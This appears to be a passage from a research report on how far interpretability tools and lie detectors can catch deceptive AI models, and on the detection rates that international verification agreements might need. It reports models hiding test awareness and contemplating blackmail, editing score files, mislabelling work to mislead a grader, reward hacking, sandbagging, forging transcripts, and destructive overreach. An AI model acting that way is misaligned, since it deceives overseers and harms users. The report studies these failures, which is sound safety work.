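A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem for testers only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic checked whether it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the method that impressed Google DeepMind's team. According to Henry, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, and said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. A black-box test alone would therefore have given a misbehaviour rate of zero. When researchers steered the model's activations away from that suspicion, the rate rose to as much as 8% or 9%, although most settings gave between 0% and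 5%. Random changes to the activations had no such effect. Even the highest rate was no higher than the previous model's, which was about 11%, and Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic described another tool that bears on unspoken reasoning, called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Researchers make this calculation by measuring how a tiny change in an activation *h* would alter the model's final-layer activations *h*<sub>final</sub>, from which it chooses its words. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

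*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*.

Averaging removes what is specific to one text and leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Multiplying a new activation by *J* and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The list includes "spider", which is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so it was using the pattern in its reasoning.

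The researchers applied the lens to the blackmail scenario. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model never resorted to blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns for such words. This agrees with the steering experiment on the same model, though interpreting both results this way depends on the assumption that removing a pattern removes only the model's suspicion that the scenario is fake.

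The lens also worked on a model that had learned to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model began answering ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", and nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model. These words appeared even when the code looked unremarkable, which is what a monitor would need. However, the researchers already knew that this model wrote sabotaged code. A blind test would have to include many models without this flaw, some of them doing honest work on fraud or security, where the same words might appear.

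The lens is a simpler calculation than a verbaliser and has less scope to invent things, but it leaves more for the reader to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The patterns it reads also account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity, and much of what a model does bypasses them. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns, the model named the wrong language but went on writing fluent Spanish. If deception became equally automatic with practice, the lens might not show it.

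### How far planted problems resemble real ones

Most of these success rates come from tests on problems that researchers planted, and nobody knows how closely those problems resemble faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be too easy a test, because narrow additional training changes a small and readable part of a network. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely through the network.

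Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about sandbagging in writing. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might adapt when investigators tried to draw out its abilities.

How researchers plant a fault strongly affects how easily it can be found. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similar variation in medical models with planted biases. Among models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original's conversational quality. This is a problem for auditors because commercial models normally have excellent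 conversational quality. Among models with a racial bias, the lens revealed more in those that were more accurate in their own field, so there doesn't seem to be a simple rule for correcting the estimates.

### What interpretability added in released models

Problems in released models arise naturally, so researchers have no complete list of them against which to check the tools' findings. It therefore helps to look at how each problem was found. In most of the cases Anthropic has described, people could see the misbehaviour without examining the model's internals, and interpretability helped to explain it.

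| Case | What was visible from outside | What the internals added |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian and other languages | The answers | A suggestion about the cause, which led researchers to faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's wrong result and didn't mention it | The mismatch, found by automated behavioural tests | Evidence that the model relied on an answer it had already worked out |
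| Opus 4.6 edited a score file to improve its results | The edit | The word "manipulation" as it typed the false values |
| Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro (a shortcut in code) and labelled its work as macro-free | The macro and the false label | Signs that it was trying to mislead a grader |
| Opus 4.6 recognised tests | Very little, except in the blackmail test | Most of the evidence |

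The language case is the most convincing explanation. The descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user's true first language as Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced vodka with champagne. From these descriptions, they guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they confirmed this without the tool by finding such examples.

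In the case of the ignored tool, someone reading the transcript might suspect that the model had set out to deceive the user. But the descriptions of its internals referred to deception only at the point where it gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to hide it. A second interpretability method supported the account of how the model reached its answer.

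White-box findings now appear regularly in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The card for Opus 4.6 has sections on suppressing the model's internal recognition that it is being tested, estimating recognition that it doesn't voice, and comparing the internals of different models. According to the card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

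There was similar evidence for Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's card, reports that the model posted confidential code publicly and shut down every user's evaluations when asked to end only one. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. If their labels are right, the features help distinguish a blunder from knowing misconduct, but people already knew about the misconduct.

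The clearest exception to this pattern is the finding that models can recognise a test without saying so, which testers would have known little about without white-box methods. The finding is valuable, but it concerns the conditions of a test rather than a model's aims. To answer Nanda's doubts, interpretability would have to reveal a dangerous aim in a model whose behaviour had given investigators no reason to suspect one, and none of the cases in the table does that.

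### The investigation at OpenAI

Outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face worked mainly from what the agents had written, though the attack would have been an obvious occasion to use interpretability tools. They depended on OpenAI for this evidence. Redwood Research says that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR (2026) had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but made two more, one to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts and another to obtain a more complete set.

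OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers couldn't ask this model questions. That is consistent with Henry's conclusion that, as far as the reports say, no one read the model's internals. But his word search can't rule out that OpenAI's staff examined the model without publishing what they found.

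Investigators who have a model's weights can recompute its activations by running the saved text from an incident through the model again, so they may not need a recording made at the time. Recomputing them would have been harder in this case because the agents forged parts of the transcripts. Rerunning those parts would show how the model responds to the forged text, which may differ from what it was computing during the incident.

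## Whether a detection rate can be measured and proved

A tool could catch nearly every deceptive model without anyone being able to prove that it does. To measure its error rates, researchers need cases they know are deceptive and cases they know are honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the deceptive cases they need, and that this is the main obstacle to detecting deception. The faults planted in auditing games are only a partial substitute, because a model that acts on a planted fault may not be trying to deceive anyone.

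### Why it is hard to label a model deceptive

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Whether an answer fits this definition depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and the same answer often has a more innocent explanation.

A model's apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A detector of strategic deception should catch the poker player's kind, but a lot of the test material looks more like the opossum's. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, for example, is probably just responding to the name. A harder case is a model that was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities when it summarised loan applications, while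 a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. This could have been a plan to conceal the bias or only a habit of wording, and nobody can tell which from the summaries.

A model that appears to lie may also be playing a role. Most models present themselves as honest assistants and have rarely deceived anyone unprompted, so researchers often test them by putting them in a story. In one story, the model guards secret documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a novelist would. Under the test's rules, the answer is a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction for someone who wanted fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked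 the model who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish what a model believes, then assume that it believes the same in the next. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, repeating it was not a lie.

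Researchers can settle some of these cases by definition, but the definition they choose affects the error rates. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its normal role, even when someone has told the model to play a flat-earther. The paper uses this definition for safety reasons, because the reader gets the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. If a detector flags the flat-earther's answer, the result is a correct detection under this definition but a false alarm under one that requires an intention to mislead. A government that received a detection rate from a rival would have to ask which definition the rival had used.

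### Substitutes for known cases

One substitute is to label a conversation deceptive only if the model writes in its chain of thought that it means to deceive. Smith and colleagues think these labels are sound for current models. But a dataset built this way either leaves out deception that the model doesn't write about or labels it honest, so a detector that only reacted to words about deceiving would get an excellent score.

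Another approach is to train a model to hold a belief and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute with Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of their models believes its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to a bakery, but says it doesn't know her gender when she asks. The researchers discarded conversations whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested the models on new tasks where the user's gender was relevant. Models trained from Qwen 3.5 showed the belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from Qwen 3.6 showed it in 78%.

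Cooney and colleagues did this because they doubted the earlier test models. They examined seven families and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. Many of the families, including most of AuditBench, use Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at reporting its own behaviour. Even without a planted fault, it claimed to have four of the AuditBench behaviours in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. If a model claims behaviours it doesn't have, its denials aren't good evidence that it knows what it is hiding.

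Even the improved test is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it really believes, and that already requires a way of detecting the lie. Their collection can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, and it must leave out the ones a government would most want to know about. Measuring a detection rate on this collection is like estimating how much tax evasion inspectors miss by looking only at the cases they have solved.

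Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody could currently show that it did, and a company would need to show this before taking a costly step, such as halting a release, based on the detector's output alone.

### Probe scores on unfamiliar lies

In 2025, Apollo Research reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe judges an answer by its average score over many tokens, but the code set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the average scores of whole answers, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The probe was the same in both cases, so an outsider who couldn't rerun the test would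 not have learned of the difference.

The scores drop further when the lies are unlike those in the training examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes separated deceptive answers from honest ones perfectly on familiar material. On two unfamiliar collections combined, the best score for ranking deceptive answers above honest ones was 0.722, where 0.5 is chance. In the first collection, as in the training examples, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the model's instructions differed; the best score was 0.992. In the second, the deception was in what the model said, and the best score was 0.706. A probe can succeed on the first collection by detecting an instruction to lie, which a developer could find by reading the instructions.

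Von Klinski and colleagues tested this suspicion. They had three models answer nearly 1,500 questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a medieval physician. They then placed both answers after the character's instructions, so that a probe could no longer use the instructions to tell them apart. On Llama 3.3 70B, the ranking score of Cooney and colleagues' probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the two answers in the wrong order.

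Another of their tests shows what some probes had learned to detect instead. The model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The probe then compares "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction, with "(13)", which is true but doesn't. Almost every earlier probe scored the false answer higher. Models normally follow instructions and tell the truth at the same time, and these probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

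Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by training a new probe on examples that included orders to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama when the instructions were the same, and stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models. This is encouraging because the fix took only better training examples. But a probe can pass every test for known shortcuts and still rely on an unknown one. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect on all three shortcut tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

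Cooney and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison. They first used prompts that gave 31 models a wide range of reasons to lie in answer to trivia questions. They then used the models they had trained to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
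|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Black-box test using 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would catch 31% of the lies, and one with 0.52 would catch 5%. The real false-alarm rates may have differed, because the researchers set the thresholds on ordinary requests. Apollo's probe still had a ranking score of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it could partly tell them from honest answers, and part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold. An investigator would need labelled lies from the same model to know where to move the threshold.

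A language model that read the chain of thought scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues still find it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit. A more ambitious use would be to show, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a secret goal, but they call this "well out of reach for current methods".

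### Cheating is easier to score

Some misconduct leaves traces that people can check without examining a model's internals. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three common benchmarks.

Goodfire's researchers derived a direction from simple, made-up coding examples and looked for other text that activated it. They found a passage about computers designed to score well on speed tests and another about a program that hid information in an image to cheat. Neither is a coding task, so the direction probably represents something general, like gaming a measure. It might also activate when a model is only discussing cheating, which would cause false alarms in honest work on the subject.

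Goodfire reports that its probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. In its summary, Goodfire describes detection as working "quite effectively" but gives no error rate. When a probe flags a case and a monitor doesn't, someone also has to find out which is right. This is often possible with reward hacking, because the record may show that the model copied a remembered solution. But Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising a test and reasoning about hidden checks, either of which a model might do without cheating.

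The high rate of reward hacking also makes a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they might be later. Suppose a probe catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, 94% of its alarms are correct. If developers then use it to bring reward hacking down to 1% of runs, only 14% of its alarms are correct, although its detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

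Researchers can measure a detection rate when the behaviour is visible some other way, as with reward hacking. This is useful to developers, who can't read every transcript, but it doesn't help with deception that leaves no outward trace.

### How many cases a claim needs

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and had correctly labeled deceptive cases, they would need many of them to prove a high detection rate. If a detector's true detection rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is *p<sup>n</sup>*. A detector with a rate of 90% would catch ten out of ten about 35% of the time, so ten successes would not show that a detector's rate is above 90%.

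To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *p*, the researchers need a test that a detector below that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time. If they allow no misses, the condition is

*p<sup>n</sup>* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

For a rate of 95%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so they need 59 cases. If they decide beforehand to allow one miss, they must add the chance of exactly one miss, *n*(1 − *p*)*p*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, to the left-hand side, and the numbers of cases needed rise by more than half.

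| Detection rate to prove | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each number in the middle column is roughly three divided by the miss rate. To prove a rate of 99.9%, which Nanda tentatively called high reliability, researchers would therefore need about ten times as many cases as for 99%. They would also need a detector whose true rate was above 99.9%. A detector with a true rate of exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss, whereas one with a rate of 99.99% has a 74% chance.

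At its most sensitive setting, the *AgentDecept* probe caught all 37 false reports in its test. Even if those 37 runs were independent, the same calculation proves only that the probe's detection rate on such reports is at least 92%. The calculation also applies to false alarms. Proving that a detector wrongly flags at most 1% of honest models would require testing it on 299 honest models with no false alarms.

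Label errors limit the detection rate a test can establish, however many cases it uses. If 1% of the supposed lies are really honest answers, a perfect detector will seem to miss 1% of lies, and no test on those cases can establish a rate of 99.9%. Real collections can have much higher error rates. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Cooney and colleagues had a second model recheck part of Liars' Bench, a widely used set of labelled lies. In that part, a model gives wrong answers to someone with a harmful purpose. The second model disputed 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but labels disputed this often can't be used to establish a 99.9% detection rate.

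### Why near-copies don't count

Nearly 3,000 cases are hard to collect because they must be independent. A computer can produce that many transcripts in an afternoon, but if a thousand transcripts come from one model with one secret, a probe will probably catch all of them or none, depending on whether it recognises that secret. Researchers then learn about as much from the thousand transcripts as they would from one.

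Most tests fall between these extremes. Suppose researchers test 3,000 transcripts, 50 from each of 60 planted problems. If *r* is the correlation between results on the same problem, the number of independent cases is roughly 3,000 / (1 + 49*r*), by a standard approximation. When *r* is 0.2, that is about 278, which isn't quite enough to prove a detection rate of 99%. When *r* is 1, it is 60, which is enough to prove a rate of 95%.

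Existing collections of planted problems are small by this standard. The next table shows the highest detection rate that each could prove if a detector caught every problem in it. That rate depends on what counts as an independent case.

| Collection | What counts as a case | Number | Highest rate a perfect score could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Each trained model | 13 | 79% |
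| Cooney and colleagues | Each type of hidden behaviour | 7 | 65% |
| AuditBench | Each trained model | 56 | 94.8% |
| AuditBench | Each type of hidden behaviour | 14 | 81% |

The rows that count types of behaviour are probably more accurate, because four AuditBench models that learned the same secret in different ways are still much more alike than four models with unrelated secrets. To prove a 99% detection rate, someone would have to invent about 299 different kinds of deception, plant each in a model, and check that the model really held the belief it was hiding.

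The formula also holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the deception the detector will face in use, and nobody can sample deception that hasn't yet appeared. Cooney and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise a trial of lie detectors and lie more clumsily in it than it would later. They suggest contests in which one team builds deceptive models to defeat the detectors. A detector that survived would deserve more trust than one with a high score on easy cases. But the contest would have to put as much pressure on the detector as the training of a leading model does, and research teams have far less computing power than that training uses.

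### From one model to the next

A probe reads a direction in one model's activations, and another model may represent concepts differently. Cooney and colleagues therefore retrained their probes for every model, including each one they had taught to lie. Only the method of training a probe carries over, and its results vary widely between models. Probes trained with Apollo's method scored between 0.64 and 0.95 on lies that models were instructed to tell. Using more varied training examples raised the method's balanced accuracy on Qwen 3.6 27B from 0.84 to 0.92, but lowered it on Qwen 3.5 27B, the previous version of the same model, from 0.95 to 0.82.

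The test cases don't always carry over from one model to another either. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, a user said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it wasn't deceiving the user. Another model might give the same letter without explaining, so researchers have to check the labels again for each model. Some lies also appear only in models trained to tell them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) set out to test lie probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie, but had data on all three for only one of its four models.

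If a recipe had worked on every model for several years, people would have some reason to trust it on the next, as they trust a new aircraft from an experienced maker, but that record wouldn't replace the 299 cases on the new model. Cooney and colleagues found a trend that supports some trust. All four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models, perhaps because such models represent honesty more clearly. But the trend is loose and covers only lies told on instruction. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.73, well below its median. A new model is also not a random draw from the old ones, because developers change their training methods and try to make each model do things the last one couldn't.

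### When developers train on the detector's signal

Detectors can lose accuracy when developers train models against them. This became a more practical concern on 5 November 2026, when Goodfire announced a technique that uses probe signals as rewards in training. Harry Booth describes the main experiment in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire gave models a series of maths puzzles and a file with the answers, which they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. When the training also penalised activity that a probe flagged as reward hacking, they almost stopped. The researchers then gave the models chess problems. Models trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained with it.

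This is good evidence that the technique changed what the models did, because anyone can see whether a model opened a file. Developers couldn't check so directly whether a penalty on deceptive intentions had worked. If a probe stopped detecting those intentions, they might still be there in a form the probe misses. Some researchers regard training on internal signals as taboo for this reason.

Thomas Fel, one of Goodfire's authors, replies that a changed pattern isn't necessarily lost. According to Booth, he says that recalibrating the probe could recover the pattern in Goodfire's experiments, and that more sophisticated statistical tools could find it where recalibration failed. Other work supports this. In a toy case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers stopped an image model from relying on the background of bird photographs, but the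 background could still be detected in its activations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that a probe used to train a model not to make things up still worked as a monitor afterwards.

These results show that training on a signal does not necessarily destroy it. But they come from small models, and Goodfire has so far tried the November technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, still lists the possible loss of monitorability among the remaining obstacles.

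Recalibrating a probe also requires new labelled examples. These are easy to get for the background of a photograph or whether a file was opened, but for deception, developers again need to know which cases are deceptive. They also can't carry over the detection rate they measured before, because a recalibrated probe is a new detector applied to a changed model.

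## How reliable the evidence must be for an agreement between states

States have signed many arms-control treaties without expecting to catch every violation. The standards they set for how much uncertainty to accept are a natural starting point for AI, but those standards assume that the danger comes from a government that cheats. An agreement on AI would also have to account for governments that act in good faith but have been deceived by their own models.

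### What arms control has asked for

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A treaty can meet this standard even if small violations go undetected. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded that limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the military balance.

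American law also treats verifiability as a matter of degree. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress how far the government can verify each part of an arms-control agreement. For New START, a resolution published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee required the president to certify every year that the United States had sufficient means for "effective monitoring" and "timely warning".

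Officials have sometimes put numbers on their confidence that they could detect violations. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes a scale that Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, explained in 1979. A 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence", and a 10% to 50% chance as "low". O'Neill objects that a detection rate means little by itself, because an inspector could reach 100% by declaring a violation whatever the evidence showed, and the false alarms would then cause the treaty to collapse.

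Someone also has to decide what the evidence means. The Congressional Research Service calls this step essentially political, because the information will almost certainly leave some doubts and leaders must judge whether the doubts matter.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. It accepts in its safeguards glossary that it can't give absolute assurance, and aims for credible assurance instead. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

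| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These figures set how large a diversion inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. Inspectors can then choose the probability of detecting it. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects, such as a dummy in place of real fuel.

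Random sampling makes such a target possible. Suppose a store holds 100 fuel assemblies, and a state would have to replace 10 of them with dummies to divert a significant quantity. Inspectors who measure 7 assemblies at random have a 53% chance of picking at least one dummy. If they measure 20, the chance is 90%. Inspectors can calculate these chances before they arrive, provided that their instruments detect every dummy they measure.

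AI inspectors can't set a target in this way because there is no agreed significant quantity of deception. Taking more measurements won't necessarily raise the detection rate either, because a probe may miss a particular kind of deception every time.

They may also have less time. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and several months, but a state could put a finished model to use about as fast as it can copy the weights to other computers. In timing, a training run is therefore more like low-enriched uranium, and a finished model is more like plutonium metal. An inspection before release leaves time to respond, but a yearly inspection of models already in use would often come too late.

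After the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Likewise, even if inspectors could prove that every declared AI model was honest, they would still know nothing about models that a state had kept secret.

### What the studies of AI verification propose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the models have the properties the agreement requires. They must also account for the use of known data centres and confirm that there are no hidden ones.

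For these tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and use security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, but that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

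Most of these methods establish which models, data and code a state has used, so that inspectors can test the right ones. They don't establish that the tests work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors can prove that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, someone must still show that the limit addresses the actual danger.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar position from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that states can train large models across many small data centres and will use AI for secret military work. Even so, they think that states could verify rules about computations in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not yet. Such a rule might require a developer to run a particular test before releasing a model. Inspectors could confirm that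 the developer had run the test, but the model might have passed it by sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development based on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But they found this hard to discuss given the field's "underdeveloped understanding" of AI safety, so they substituted limits on the computing power used for training.

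Computing power is much easier to measure than a model's honesty. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of those chip-hours, and a forbidden training run would need 1 million, the unexplained 200,000 are too few for a violation. Inspectors can reach this conclusion without understanding any model.

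The limit is useful partly because it keeps states from training very large models that could deceive them. But it rules out safe models of the same size, and better algorithms can make smaller training runs dangerous. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover what developers do with a model after its main training. States would have less need for such blunt limits if they could check a model's aims directly, which is why interpretability could matter so much to an agreement.

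The treaty-grade audits that Brundage and colleagues propose also concentrate on preventing people from falsifying evidence. How reliable a test of the model itself has to be depends on what the states are worried about.

### Deterring a state that means to cheat

Consider a state that is deciding whether to break an agreement on purpose, perhaps by training a model to hide a forbidden ability. Compared with complying, it would gain *G* if nobody found out and lose *P* if inspectors caught it. If the probability of detection is *d*, the average value of cheating is

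(1 − *d*)*G* − *dP*.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which happens when

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*).

| Gain from cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| A third of the loss | 25% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% |
| 3 times the loss | 75% |
| 9 times the loss | 90% |
| 99 times the loss | 99% |

A method that misses a quarter of violations can therefore deter a state that has three times as much to gain as to lose. The IAEA likewise expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect violations, though it considers the strength of the effect essentially impossible to quantify.

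Deterrence might fail if a government believed that the first superintelligent system would give it a permanent advantage. It might then think that *G* was hundreds of times larger than any penalty, and by the same calculation no realistic detection rate would be enough to deter it. Other states could try to increase *P*, for example by agreeing penalties in advance. They could also reduce *G* by inspecting early, because a state caught during training has not yet gained much.

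Interpretability doesn't have to detect enough violations on its own. Deliberate cheating involves people who know about it, so whistleblowers and intelligence agencies may also reveal it. Suppose they would catch 60% of violations and interpretability would independently catch 40%. Together they would catch 76%, just above the 75% that the state in the example requires, even though interpretability alone would miss most violations.

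False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish states that comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state with probability *f*, and the accusation costs it the same *P*, the required detection probability rises to

(*G* + *fP*) / (*G* + *P*).

When *G* is three times *P*, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the requirement from 75% to about 76%, and a 20% rate raises it to 80%. If inspectors accused everyone, a state would have no reason to comply.

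A more serious difficulty is that a cheating state might have a copy of the inspectors' probe. It could then run the probe on its own model first, and either retrain the model until it passes or not submit it at all. A state that hides nuclear material can't prepare in this way, because it doesn't know which items the inspectors will choose at random. A probe with a 90% detection rate on other people's models may have almost no chance of catching a model that its makers have already checked with the same probe. To preserve the deterrent, inspectors would have to keep part of the test secret or change it often.

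A state caught with a deceptive model could also claim that it didn't know about the deception. Because the claim might be true, other governments might hesitate to punish the state. If this doubt halved the expected penalty in the case where *G* is three times *P*, the required detection probability would rise from 75% to 86%.

### Faults that the developer doesn't know about

Deterrence can't prevent accidental faults, because nobody decides to create them. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can't reveal them either, because nobody knows about them. States would therefore need interpretability most for detecting these faults, and a high miss rate would do the most harm with them.

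Suppose inspectors examine 40 models a year and 5% of them, or 2, have a serious hidden fault. If the inspectors' method misses 10% of faulty models, one will pass every five years on average. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 38 sound models, it will produce 1.9 false alarms and 1.8 correct ones a year, so about half of all flags will be wrong. These results depend strongly on how common such faults are, which nobody knows.

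| Share of models with a hidden fault | Faulty models missed per year | Models flagged per year | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02 | 2.2 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 3.7 | 51% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8.8 | 18% |

One missed fault every five years might be acceptable if the fault makes a model occasionally destroy a customer's files. If a missed fault could lead to a catastrophe, states might want no more than one in a century. With 2 faulty models a year, that would require a miss rate of at most 0.5%, and demonstrating it would take about 600 independent test cases with no misses.

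States could also reach that goal if developers produced fewer faulty models. If developers reduced the share of models that are faulty from 5% to 0.5%, the same method would miss one faulty model every 50 years. Nearly all its alarms would then be false, so governments would need the patience to keep investigating them.

Averages can give a false sense of security. Developers often train several models by similar methods, so the same fault might appear in many of them and escape the same test each time. Inspectors might find nothing wrong for 20 years and then discover that they had passed several faulty models.

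Hidden faults are in one respect easier to deal with than cheating, because the government whose model is at fault normally wants to know about it. A flag therefore need not be an accusation, and the developer could investigate privately and tell the inspectors what it found. Two false alarms a year would be tolerable if each meant a few weeks of extra work, but not if each shut down the country's most important model.

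### What to do about a flag

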